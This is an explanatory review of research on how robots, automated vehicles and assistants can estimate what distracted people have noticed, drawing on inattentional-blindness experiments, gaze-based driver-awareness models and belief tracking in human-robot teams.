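# How robots, vehicles and assistants can account for limited human attention

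## What people notice and what machines assume they notice

Mobile robots, automated vehicles and software assistants work close to people, who see only part of a room at any moment, look away, forget, and sometimes fail to notice something they are looking straight at. But engineers have often written the software for these machines as if everyone nearby perceived everything that mattered. Research in robotics, psychology and traffic safety offers better approaches, from estimating what a person has noticed to adding protection for when the estimate is wrong.

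Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor and a person walks towards it, reading a phone. The robot's designers expected people to drift to one side when something approaches, as walkers usually do, so the robot holds a course that relies on the person to move aside too. The person has not seen it and keeps walking straight. By the time the robot's sensors show that the person isn't moving aside, the gap has nearly closed, and the robot has to brake hard or swerve.

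Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, study this kind of meeting and argue that a distracted walker leaves collision avoidance entirely to the robot. They cite observational research that puts the share of distracted pedestrians in public places between 12% and 45%. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, describe near-collisions even between people who are watching each other, in which each walker misjudges the side the other will take. Those walkers can both correct the mistake, but in the hospital corridor only the robot can.

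Two terms from planning research help to locate the error. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. "Step aside when a robot comes close" is a crude policy, and a robot's planner needs a guess like this about the person before it can choose its own path. A *cost function* scores each candidate movement, usually as a weighted sum of concerns such as collision risk and lost time, and the planner looks for the movement with the lowest score. (Other researchers write of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Tadano and colleagues use a cost map, a floor plan that assigns some places a high cost. The high-cost zone reaches 0.3 metres around the predicted path of an attentive walker and 0.5 metres around that of a distracted one. In the hospital corridor, the designers' mistake was the policy they attributed to the person,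 though their cost function may be sound.

### The full-awareness assumption

The *full-awareness assumption* is the design assumption that a person perceives everything relevant in the shared space. A machine's *awareness estimate* is the probability it assigns to a person having noticed a particular object or event. The full-awareness assumption sets that estimate to 1 for every relevant object and event at every moment, wherever the person is looking. Assuming that people will cooperate is a separate mistake, because a person may see a robot and still decline to move. Tadano and colleagues criticize robots that make both mistakes by treating all pedestrians as attentive and cooperative.

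The assumption appears in several branches of the field. Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, write that research on human-robot teamwork often "presumes an omniscient human collaborator". Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, find it in work on legibility, the property of movement that lets an observer infer a robot's intention quickly and confidently. It also affects machines that learn by watching people. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), the usual methods for inferring what people want from what they do assume that people act on a complete picture of the task with unlimited attention.

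In *Social Navigation Planning Based on People's Awareness of Robots*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a planner that infers whether each person has noticed the robot and keeps its distance from those who seem not to have, whom they considered the hardest to predict. Tadano and colleagues therefore go too far when they later state that no existing navigation method allows for the difference between attentive and distracted pedestrians.

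Designers assume that the person knows everything mostly because it is simple: the software then needs only one picture of the world. Otherwise, it also needs a picture of the world as the person believes it to be, and the planner has to consider combinations of the two. Hsu and colleagues keep this second picture, and they had to devise a planner that works at two levels of detail because the number of possible states grows exponentially. The other reason, as Goyal and colleagues point out, is that nobody can directly observe what a person believes about a robot; a camera records heads and eyes. Treating everyone as oblivious would be just as simple, but hallway research that Goyal and colleagues review found that very wide detours look inefficient to the people being avoided.

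In driving, expectations about attention are set out as a list of roles. The usual list is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drive |
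| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and supervise |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, under set conditions | Be ready to take over when asked |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under set conditions and brings itself to a safe state if something fails | Nothing while the system is on |
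| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Nothing while the system is on |

Level 2 is *supervised automation* and Level 3 is *conditional automation*. Unlike a Level 2 driver, a Level 3 driver may stop watching the road, but still has to notice the system's requests to take over and obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension part.

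The levels describe the role that the design gives each party, whatever the person does. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control switched on, and who "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". This is a sensible way to sort vehicles, but an engineer can't infer what a driver has seen from the fact that the car is at Level 2. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that the scheme remains the prevalent one, despite complaints about its clarity, and that a clearly better replacement is hard to propose.

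### How awareness fails

The simplest reason a person misses an object is that it lies outside their *field of view*, the region they can see at a given moment. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) give the width of the whole visual field as more than 200 degrees. Hsu and colleagues use 120 degrees, roughly the part that both eyes can see at once. A robot coming up from behind is outside both ranges. In Hsu and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a robot designed on the full-awareness assumption puts an onion on a chopping board behind the person, who never learns that it is there.

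An object may also be in the right direction but hidden behind a door or a trolley. These are the easy cases for a machine because both depend on positions and angles, and a robot with a decent map can work out the lines of sight.

People see sharply only through the fovea, which covers about 2 degrees at the centre of the visual field, and sharpness is already falling off within 5 degrees. They make up for this by moving their eyes in rapid jumps, called saccades, with a short rest, called a *fixation*, between jumps. In the periphery, which makes up more than 95% of the visual field, people detect motion well but see little detail, especially in clutter. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of a driver who can tell from the corner of an eye that pedestrians are waiting at the kerb but cannot identify them. Similarly, someone looking at a phone may have a robot well inside their field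 of view but see it only as a moving shape above the screen.

Traffic researchers often use a "useful field of view", the area from which a person can take in information during one fixation, and set it at about 30 degrees. Age, fatigue and mental workload reduce it. The 30-degree figure is too uncertain to be a reliable cut-off for designers. Some later studies extend the field to 70 degrees, and recent work suggests that a heavy workload weakens vision across the whole visual field, no more at the edges than elsewhere.

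Measuring angles will not catch some failures. Drivers at T-junctions look towards an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it, an error common enough to have a name, "looked but failed to see". In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) separate six things the phrase could mean. In some, vision falls short because the image was too degraded to recognise or never reached consciousness. In others, the person saw the object but forgot it or was not confident enough to report it. The remedy depends on the case. Brighter clothing may help with poor perception, but it does little for a driver who saw the motorcycle and then forgot it.

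This kind of forgetting does seem to happen. Nartker and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers waiting to pull out sometimes failed to report an oncoming motorcycle even after looking directly at it, although an eye tracker would have recorded them as having checked. These failures were more common when drivers made more head movements between looking at the motorcycle and answering, as one would expect if later glances had overwritten the earlier one.

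People's knowledge of a scene also goes out of date. In the model that Hsu and colleagues use, a person keeps believing that an object is where they last saw it until they look again and find it gone. Even when people look again, they can miss large changes if a blink, a saccade or a passing obstruction covers the moment of change, an effect called change blindness. Motion usually reveals the change, but when experimenters removed that cue, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even after being told to watch for them.

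### Two experiments on missing the obvious

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. Simons and Chabris (1999) ran the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Gorillas in our midst*. They filmed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Between 44 and 48 seconds into the 75-second film, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a full gorilla costume walked through the players for five seconds. Each observer watched one version and counted one team's passes. In the easier task they kept a single total, and in the harder one they counted bounced and aerial passes separately. Half the versions showed the players and the intruder as superimposed transparent images, and the other half showed them as solid. This made 16 conditions, with 12 observers in each.

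Of the 192 observers, 46% did not notice the intruder. Even with the solid films, 33% still missed it. The harder counting task raised the share who missed it from 36% to 55%. The famous version, in which the gorilla stops to thump its chest, was an extra condition with 12 observers, half of whom missed it. So the claim that half of all people miss the gorilla rests on a very small group, though the larger experiment found a similar rate.

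For a designer, the most useful result is that observers following the team in black shirts noticed the black gorilla 58% of the time, compared with 27% of the time for those following the team in white. The gorilla was just as large and close in both cases, but the observers were looking for different things. Even a big or brightly lit robot may therefore go unnoticed by a person reading messages, who is not looking for anything that resembles a robot.

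Pedestrians, unlike people watching a film, have a practical interest in what lies ahead, so Hyman, Boss and colleagues (2010), in *Did you see the unicycling clown?*, tested attention outdoors. They had a clown ride a unicycle beside a busy diagonal path across a university square, and they stopped people at the far side to ask whether they had noticed anything unusual. Jarrett (2010), in *Talking on a mobile phone, you're less likely to notice the unicycling*, gives the results for 151 walkers. Only 25% of those talking on a phone had noticed the clown, compared with 51% of people walking alone without a device, 61% of people listening to music and 71% of people walking in pairs.

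The phone group had only 24 members, and the walkers chose whether to make a call, so the exact gap should be read with some caution. Lack of time does not explain it, since phone users took nearly 83 seconds to cross the square, against about 75 for people alone without a device, according to Live Science's *Cell-Phone Users Can't Spot a Clown on a Unicycle*. The results for pairs and music listeners suggest that having a companion or something in the ears does not explain it either. These phone users were talking and had their eyes free, whereas the person in the hospital corridor is reading.

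Newer work suggests that the word "blindness" overstates what people miss. Nartker and colleagues report that people who say they noticed nothing unusual still do better than chance when asked whether the unexpected object was on the left or the right. Some of them evidently took in more than they were willing to report. This matters for theories of perception but is of little help to a robot's designers, who need the person to act on what they saw.

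### From noticing to understanding

A person who notices the robot may still misjudge it. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what it will do next. Someone who glances up from the phone may see the robot but think it is parked, which is a failure at the second level. Or they may see that it is moving but wrongly expect it to stop, which is a failure at the third.

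Endsley (1988), in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*, also gave researchers a way to measure situation awareness. The experimenter runs a realistic simulation, freezes it without warning and questions the person at each of the three levels. In a simulated corridor, the questions might be where the robot is, whether it is moving, and on which side it will pass. The experimenter can then check the answers against the simulation. This is a large advantage over asking people to rate their own awareness, because they cannot report what they do not know they missed. Jarrett notes that the walkers who missed the clown were generally surprised to hear of it. SAGAT's weakness is that people learn from the questions what to look out for. Simons and Chabris avoided that problem by showing each observer a single film.

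A robot in a corridor cannot stop the scene and ask people what they have noticed, so it has to judge from their behaviour. The obvious sign is whether a person moves out of the way, but Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, show that this can be misleading. They placed a signboard on a campus path, noted when each of 141 walkers moved to avoid it, and questioned them 15 feet further on. Nobody walked into the board, yet of those who agreed to answer, only 63% of the people on phones knew that they had passed one, compared with 83% of the others. The people who did not know had still steered round the board, though some may have seen it and forgotten it within a few steps.

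The signboard data also make a good example of a *Bayesian update*, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule multiplies the old probability by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then divides by how likely the evidence is overall. Of the 90 walkers who were not on the phone and who answered, 75 had noticed the board, so a machine that knew nothing else about such a walker should start from an awareness estimate of 83%. Now suppose that it sees the walker leave the sidestep until the last five feet. Nine of the 90 did that, and only five of the nine had noticed the board:

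$$P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{late}) = \frac{P(\text{late} \mid \text{noticed})\,P(\text{noticed})}{P(\text{late})} = \frac{(5/75)(75/90)}{9/90} = \frac{5}{9}$$

The estimate drops from 83% to 56%. Nine people are far too few to base a robot's design on, but the calculation would work the same way with a larger sample. For walkers on the phone, however, the timing of the sidestep doesn't change the estimate, because about 63% of them had noticed the board whether they moved early or late.

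## Estimating what a person has noticed from gaze and position

The timing of a step aside reveals little about what a pedestrian on the phone has noticed, but their gaze may reveal more. Most research on this concerns drivers, who sit still in front of a camera and whose cars could omit many needless warnings if the system could detect what they had already noticed. Estimating awareness from an image of a face takes several steps. The system works out where the eyes are pointing, finds the object there, discards the moments when the eyes were jumping, and allows for peripheral vision and memory. An error at any step carries through to the final estimate.

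### From a face to an object

Eye-tracking glasses measure gaze well, but carmakers can't expect drivers to wear them, so a production car has to rely on a camera that faces the driver. Software finds the driver's face and eyes in each image, and a neural network converts them into a horizontal and a vertical gaze angle.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, tested a network of this kind on three public collections of face pictures, none of them taken in cars. Its average errors were 4.06°, 4.23° and 10.52°, lower than those of the rival methods they tried. The network also accounts for head direction, because the same eye position in the socket points somewhere else when the head turns. This cut the error from 9.10° to 6.93° on a collection that the network had not trained on.

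An error of 4° in estimating gaze direction is twice the width of the region that people see sharply. At a distance of 30 metres, it is about 2.1 metres, so a system could record a look at a car as a look at the cyclist beside it.

Calibration reduces the error by fitting the system to one person. It also maps gaze angles, measured by a camera inside the car, to points in the pictures from a camera that faces the road. Cao and colleagues fitted an equation that converts eight numbers (two gaze angles, three coordinates for head position and three angles for head orientation) into a point in the road picture. In the laboratory, nine participants looked at 25 dots in turn on a screen a metre away, and the average error fell to 0.38°. A driver on a real road has no dots to look at, so for road recordings the researchers fitted the equation to readings from eye-tracking glasses.

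The system then has to decide which object lies at that point. Drawing a rectangle around every object and choosing the one that contains the point can fail, because the point may fall in the gap between two cars, or in a corner of a rectangle where there is only road. Systems make mistakes even when the gaze point is certain. Deng, Yang and Bian (2026), in *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles*, placed 1,355 points by hand on objects in 400 street pictures and tested how well five systems could name the objects. The best two scored just over 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false identifications. Systems that began by cutting out whatever lay under the point missed many objects, because they could cut out a wheel and fail to recognise the car.

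Cao and colleagues allow for near misses. They give each object a score of $e^{-d/s}$, where $d$ is the distance from the gaze point to the object's edge (zero if the point is inside) and $s$ reflects the size of the system's usual error. They then favour the kinds of object that drivers tend to look at:

$$\text{final score} = p \times W^{k}$$

Here $p$ is the object's share of the distance scores and $W$ is a weight for its type: 1.5 for a person, 1.4 for a car, 1.0 for the road and 0.5 for the sky. The exponent $k$ runs from 0.2, when one object is clearly the closest, to 1, when several are about equally close.

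Suppose the gaze point falls on the road, 10 pixels from a pedestrian, and $s$ is 34 pixels, as in the road recordings. The road has a distance score of 1 and the pedestrian 0.75, which makes their shares 57% and 43%. These shares are nearly equal, so $k$ is almost 1. The pedestrian's final score is about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the road, so the system classifies the driver as looking at the pedestrian.

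This is usually a reasonable guess. On real roads, the system recognised 64% of looks at people with the weights and the adjustable exponent, but only 28% using distance to the edge alone. When the guess is wrong and the driver was looking at the tarmac, the weights make the system record a look at the pedestrian. This is a problem for a safety system, because the car then treats the driver as having checked the pedestrian.

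### How often the match is right

In the laboratory, Cao and colleagues' system identified the right target in 96.27% of 804 samples. Participants had just finished calibration and were following instructions to stare at one highlighted object after another. A more realistic test used *Look Both Ways*, a public set of recordings of 28 people driving on real roads in eye-tracking glasses. Accuracy was 79.92% across looks at cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights, but cars made up 7,201 of the 7,535 frames. Accuracy was 64.36% for people, on 101 frames, and about 47% for traffic lights and signs.

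They also report an overall figure of 84.82%, which includes looks at the road itself. This is a weak result, because drivers were looking at the road in 86% of the frames that counted, so a program that always answered "road" would have scored higher without identifying any objects. The calibration also favored the system, since it used 30% of the frames from each drive, spaced evenly among the frames on which the researchers then tested it.

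Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026), in *TransGaze-Object*, ran a harder test, recording 35 professional drivers for about an hour each in the dense, mixed traffic of Kanpur, India. The drivers again wore eye-tracking glasses to establish what they were actually looking at. The network takes a picture of the driver's face and the positions and sizes of up to 19 objects ahead, and learns to match the face to the object the driver is looking at without calculating a gaze point. On three drivers who were not in the training data, it picked the right object, or correctly answered that the driver was looking at none of them, in 59.45% of 14,673 frames. Estimating a gaze point and then matching it to an object was correct in 50.98% of frames, and always answering "none of them" would have been correct in 33%.

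The network chose the wrong object in 16% of frames. It missed a look at an object in 12%, compared with 23% for the gaze-point method, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the network's advantage. In another 13%, the network reported a look at an object when the driver was looking at the background, compared with 9% for the gaze-point method.

The Kanpur figure better indicates how accurate a car's gaze estimates would be with a new driver. The Kanpur traffic was also much busier. About 41% of the frames contained six to ten objects, while Sharma and colleagues put the average in *Look Both Ways* at four. They point out that gaze researchers usually report errors of around 6°, which makes the problem look easier than it is. These accuracies also only measure where the driver's eyes were pointing, not whether the driver noticed anything there.

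### Saccades, peripheral vision and memory

People take in nothing new during a saccade, so a gaze that sweeps across a cyclist on its way to the mirror should not count as a look at the cyclist. In *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2025) sort gaze readings into fixations and saccades and discard the saccades. When they kept the saccades, their awareness model's accuracy dropped from 72.21% to 66.67%. The two object-matching systems from 2026 process each frame separately, so they cannot tell fixations from saccades. The Kanpur frames were a fifth of a second apart, so a short fixation could begin and end between two of them.

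Peripheral vision and memory are harder to include in these estimates. Zhu, Misu and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute tried to include both in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021). They used data from 44 people who watched driving videos in a simulator and moved the wheel and pedals to match. The video stopped at eight junctions, and participants had to place the missing pedestrians or vehicles in a picture of the empty scene. This use of SAGAT, the pause-and-question method, produced 1,232 answers about 28 objects.

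To represent peripheral vision, Zhu and colleagues drew four circles around the gaze point, with radii from 2.5° to 15°. For each circle, they recorded how long each object had spent inside it, how long ago the object was last there and its average distance from the centre. For memory, they used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. One classifier scored and ranked every object in the scene, and a second used the ranking to lower the scores of objects ranked below seventh.

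Gaze distances and object positions alone gave an accuracy of 62.0%, and adding the peripheral measurements raised it only to 62.3%. Adding facts about the object instead, such as its contrast with the background, its speed and whether it would cross the car's path, raised accuracy to 69.9%. Adding both raised it to 71.5%, and the memory step then raised it to 72.4%. That last improvement is about 11 more correct answers out of 1,232, which could easily be due to chance. The facts about objects clearly helped, but people had entered some of them by hand, and a car would have to work them out itself.

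### MAAD, an early map of awareness

*MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021), from a group based largely at the Toyota Research Institute, instead describes a model that represents a person's awareness of a scene as a heat map. The map gives every point in the picture a value between 0 and 1. The paper defines "attended awareness" as the parts of a scene that a person has looked at recently and is probably still aware of. The model uses four seconds of video at five frames a second, an imprecise record of gaze, and the optical flow, which is the movement of each part of the picture from one frame to the next.

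The designers built their assumptions about attention into the training. A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a total penalty, and they added a penalty for each way in which a heat map could behave unlike human awareness. Write $M(x,t)$ for the awareness at point $x$ in frame $t$. The penalty for *decay* is

$$\sum_{x,t}\big((1-\epsilon)\,M(x,t)-M(x,t+1)\big)^2, \qquad \epsilon = 0.2$$

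This is smallest when awareness at each point falls by a fifth between frames. If nothing opposed it, only a third of the awareness would remain after one second. The penalty for *limited capacity* is

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_x M(x,t)-\sum_x M(x,t+1)\Big)^2$$

One term keeps the total estimated awareness in the picture steady, so when a driver turns to a cyclist, estimated awareness has to fall elsewhere. Another compares the awareness at a point with the awareness where optical flow carries that point in the next frame, so that awareness of a car moves with the car across the picture. This term penalises a sudden loss of awareness more than a sudden gain, because a person can notice an object in a glance but takes time to forget it. Further terms push the estimate towards 1 wherever the person is looking and towards human ratings of what the person was aware of.

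The data came from 23 participants who watched driving videos with their heads in a chin rest, as if supervising an automated car. In some sessions the researchers blurred the video, turned it upside down, told the participants to look only at the road or gave them text to read. Other people then watched clips of about ten seconds with a participant's gaze marked on them, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the participant was aware of a particular spot. The researchers rescaled the 53,983 ratings to run from 0 to 1.

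On these ratings, MAAD had a mean squared error of 0.138. A simpler method, which blurred the recent gaze points and moved them along with the optical flow, had an error of 0.425 at the same level of gaze noise. MAAD's typical error is still about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Gopinath and colleagues removed the decay term, the model's error fell to 0.073, close to half its previous value. The heat map had spread over much of the picture, so the model estimated that viewers were aware of nearly everything, which lowered its error. The researchers kept the decay term because a warning system that overestimates awareness will fail to warn people when it should.

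### A button for every object noticed

Biswas and colleagues wanted to know when a driver becomes aware of each object, which SAGAT cannot measure because it tests people only when the simulation stops. They put 20 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator, with an eye tracker in the headset, and asked them to press a button as soon as they noticed a vehicle, pedestrian or two-wheeler. The steering wheel had four buttons on the left for vehicles and four on the right for pedestrians and two-wheelers, and each button in a set indicated a direction. For example, a driver who noticed a pedestrian on the left would press the left button of the right-hand set.

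An object counted as noticed once a press matched it, and as unnoticed again if it left the driver's view for long enough and came back. The researchers kept traffic thin so that a press would usually fit only one object. Each of the 15 routes included at least one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a turning vehicle. Some drivers stopped early with nausea. The study yielded 80 drives of about four minutes each.

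The model receives one image that outlines the road users ahead and another that shows the last ten seconds of gaze as dots that fade with age. The gaze image leaves out saccades, the rapid eye movements between fixations. The system shifts older dots to allow for the car's movement. A neural network then labels each pixel as part of a noticed object, an unnoticed object or the background, and each object takes the label that most of its pixels have. The method processes a scene in 11 milliseconds, regardless of how many objects it contains.

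Biswas and colleagues tested their model on 16 drives by people who were not in the training data. Always guessing that an object was unnoticed was right 52.99% of the time. Checking whether the driver's gaze had touched the object in the last ten seconds was right 46.87% of the time. Hand-designed features adapted from the Honda work reached 65.47% accuracy, and the trained model reached 72.33%.

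| Method | Zhu and colleagues: answers at a pause | Biswas and colleagues: button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "unnoticed" | 55.8% | 52.99% |
| Treat looking as noticing | 54.9% | 46.87% |
| Hand-designed features | 72.4% | 65.47% |
| Neural network on scene and gaze pictures | Not tested | 72.33% |

The network's measured lead over the hand-designed features is probably exaggerated. Biswas and colleagues had to leave out several of the Honda features, including those for memory, and ran out of computer memory when they tried to train the older method on more than 15% of the data.

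The gaze check's failure is striking, and it has several possible explanations. A driver can notice a car from the corner of an eye, or remember one from 15 seconds ago, and the check will classify both as unnoticed. A driver can also look at a pedestrian without noticing them, and the check will classify the pedestrian as noticed. A distant car covers so few pixels that a slight tracking error can put the gaze point outside it, so the check misses a real look. The published figures don't show which error was most common. The paper's precision (0.41) and recall (0.54) for this check are also incompatible with its accuracy if 53% of the objects were unnoticed.

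On the Honda data, a gaze rule also did slightly worse than always guessing "unnoticed", so the result is probably not a quirk of one simulator. The rule counted an object as looked at if the gaze stayed within 2.5° of it for more than 120 milliseconds, which allows for tracking errors. The labels for what people had noticed came from SAGAT.

Gaze is still useful evidence of what a person has noticed. When Zhu and colleagues varied the thresholds of their rule, it ranked a randomly chosen noticed object above a randomly chosen unnoticed one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The trained network in the button study also got all its information about the driver from gaze. A machine should raise its awareness estimate after a look and lower it if no look comes. It should not simply set the estimate to 1 after a look and 0 otherwise, since that approach failed.

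Even the trained model is not yet dependable. Drivers had pressed a button to show they had noticed 27% of the objects it labelled unnoticed, so a car that acted on those labels would warn people about things they already knew. The model also missed 23% of the objects that were unnoticed by this measure. Biswas and colleagues name its lack of memory as its greatest limitation, because it starts afresh at every moment with only ten seconds of gaze. But extending the gaze record to 20 seconds reduced accuracy slightly, to 69.27%, and cutting it to five seconds reduced accuracy to 64.79%.

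### The trouble with awareness labels

All these accuracies measure agreement with a label, and nobody has a direct measure of what a driver noticed. A button press is a self-report, and it is good evidence that the driver saw something in that direction, but the lack of a press is much weaker evidence that the driver saw nothing. A driver who sees a cyclist while swerving around a pedestrian may be too busy to press the button. The cyclist is then labeled as unnoticed, and the model learns to predict button presses instead of awareness. Even drivers who respond quickly take a moment to press, and until they do, objects in the middle of their gaze are labeled as unnoticed.

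The buttons also give drivers an extra task, which affects what they look for. In the gorilla experiment, what people were looking for strongly affected what they saw. Drivers who have to report every vehicle and pedestrian probably search the road more thoroughly than distracted drivers do. Biswas and colleagues state that their method doesn't affect natural gaze behaviour, but all 20 drivers did the labelling, so there was no comparison group of ordinary drivers. How well the model would work for a distracted driver is unknown.

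Some of the labels also depend on gaze. When a press could have referred to more than one object, people chose between the candidates by reviewing the recording, and they could see where the driver had been looking. This tends to help any method that relies on gaze, so it cannot explain why the simple gaze check did so badly. It may slightly inflate the trained model's measured performance.

A more serious problem with MAAD's labels is that they are other people's guesses. Raters were asked to judge whether the viewer was aware of a spot, and were told that it "must be near the green circle at some point in the video". The green circle marked the centre of the viewer's gaze. The labels are therefore based on the assumption that people notice what they look at and miss what they don't. Someone who stared at a motorcycle and failed to see it would get a high awareness rating, and training a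 model on such ratings can't reveal that error.

SAGAT measures what people remember at the pause, so a wrong answer may come from a driver who saw the car but misremembered where it was. Zhu and colleagues added a feature for objects that had crossed the edge of an answer area in the last second, because they expected people to get those wrong. The button method can overstate what a driver is aware of, because once the driver has pressed, the object counts as noticed for as long as it remains in view, even if the driver forgets it. The two methods would give different results for a motorcycle that a driver notices and then forgets before pulling out.

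### Co-workers without eye trackers

A robot in a kitchen or a warehouse rarely gets a close view of anyone's eyes, but it can still track what a person has had the chance to see. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) presents a system that keeps two lists of objects and their locations, one for what the robot believes and one for what it thinks the person believes. The robot updates the second list only with objects in the person's view. If someone moves a plate behind the person's back, the robot changes the plate's location on its own list but not on the person's.

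Kolb and Feigh tested this in an online cooking game where a player and a robot make soup together. The player could see a half-circle reaching four squares ahead. Each round lasted up to 90 seconds, and every 30 seconds the game stopped for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. They recruited 42 people and analysed the 30 who had cooked at least one soup and answered at least one question correctly. They compared two ways of predicting each player's answers from the list of beliefs attributed to that player.

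One method used logical rules the researchers had written for each question. To predict the answer about soups, for example, it counted the ingredients and plates that the player should know about. The other method gave the same list to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with a description of the game and an instruction to answer as the player would. A prediction earned a full point if it matched the player's answer and half a point if it was a near miss on a question about location.

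When the robot could see the whole kitchen, the logical rules scored between 55% and 75% on average. GPT-4 did somewhat better, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09; the usual threshold is 0.05). When the robot could see only part of the kitchen, the two methods scored nearly the same. Kolb and Feigh conclude that a language model can replace handwritten rules, and it can also answer questions that nobody wrote a rule for. However, both methods worked from the same list, so a better language model would still lack any information missing from that list.

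Tracking what each player could see predicted the players' answers no better than assuming that they knew the true state of the kitchen, and the two methods' scores were almost identical. Players soon saw most of the changes that the questions were about. They answered wrongly because they had forgotten or misunderstood what they saw, which a record of lines of sight cannot show.

Kolb and Feigh tried 14 settings for how much the robot could see and found no significant loss of accuracy. They attribute this to their rules for keeping track of objects, but it may only show that in a small kitchen few answers depended on anything the robot had missed.

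The follow-up, *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), has a robot with a colour and depth camera follow a person through a simulated house. Most of the objects have been moved while the person was out. The robot estimates which way the person is facing from the hips and shoulders, because it cannot reliably tell which way a head is turned from across a room. It draws lines from the person to each object in roughly that direction, checks that no wall is in the way, and updates its record of where the person thinks the visible objects are. If it loses sight of the person, it assumes a plausible path between the two sightings and works out what the person would have seen along it.

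The robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by an average of 0.36 metres per object. Much of this error came from quirks of the simulator, because it was almost 0.25 metres even in a house where nothing had moved. Giving the robot perfect information about objects, poses and paths made no real difference.

But the simulated person saw every object in view and updated its beliefs by the same method as the robot. The experiment therefore tests how well the robot works out what is in a person's view and keeps track of their beliefs, but leaves out the ways people fail to notice things, as Kolb and colleagues acknowledge. They also demonstrated the software on a real robot, but gave no accuracy figures. In the hospital corridor, a robot with this software would record that a walker whose shoulders faced it had seen it, even if the walker was looking at a phone.

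In this study, the robot's rules produced a list of objects about which the person was probably mistaken, and a language model chose the ones worth mentioning for a task such as cooking or doing the laundry. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, is small enough to run locally. Given the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. When it reasoned about one object at a time, it found just 41% of the relevant objects, but 77% of its choices were relevant. These figures come from a single simulated episode with 207 queries, and the wording of the request had a large effect.

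Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no visibility test with a probability that the person noticed the object, based on how far it was from the centre of their view and how long it stayed in view. That would turn the list into a set of awareness estimates. Fitting those probabilities would require records of what people in real homes and workplaces noticed and missed, which Kolb and colleagues say nobody has collected.

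## Inferring limited attention from what a person does

A car merging onto a motorway can't clearly see other drivers' eyes, and a robot in a hospital corridor may be too far from a walker to tell where they are looking, but both machines can observe how people move. Someone who drives straight over a patch of ice probably didn't account for it in their plans, and a machine with a good model of human planning can infer from actions like this what the person was attending to.

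### Planning with part of the scene

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues propose a model of this kind, which they call *value-guided construal*. A construal is the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. It includes some of the objects in the scene and leaves out the rest. The person makes the best plan for the simplified scene and then carries it out in the real one, where the missing objects can still get in the way. The value of a construal $c$ is

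$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here VOR stands for "value of representation", $\pi_c$ is the plan made with the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan turns out in the real scene, and $|c|$ is the number of objects included. Each object lowers the VOR by one point, so it is worth including only if it improves the plan by more than one point. A driver who wants to overtake should include the car ahead and the car in the overtaking lane, because leaving out either could cause a crash. The driver should leave out a car parked at the roadside, because including it wouldn't change the plan.

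To test the model, Ho and colleagues had 161 people move a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rate how aware they had been of every obstacle. They gave higher ratings to obstacles the model included. A stricter test, with 78 people, used obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared once the dot moved, and participants later had to say which of two places an obstacle had occupied. The model predicted their answers too.

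People might remember things only because they looked at them or steered past them. To check this, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to a group with no route to plan, and had another group follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered.

In the formula, an object's position matters only through its effect on the plan. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the maze data and ran a new experiment in which participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. People who were aware of an obstacle's nearest neighbours tended to be aware of the obstacle too, whether or not it mattered to the route. The researchers averaged each obstacle's predicted importance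 with that of its neighbours within three squares, and this "spotlight" version matched the ratings better in all three datasets.

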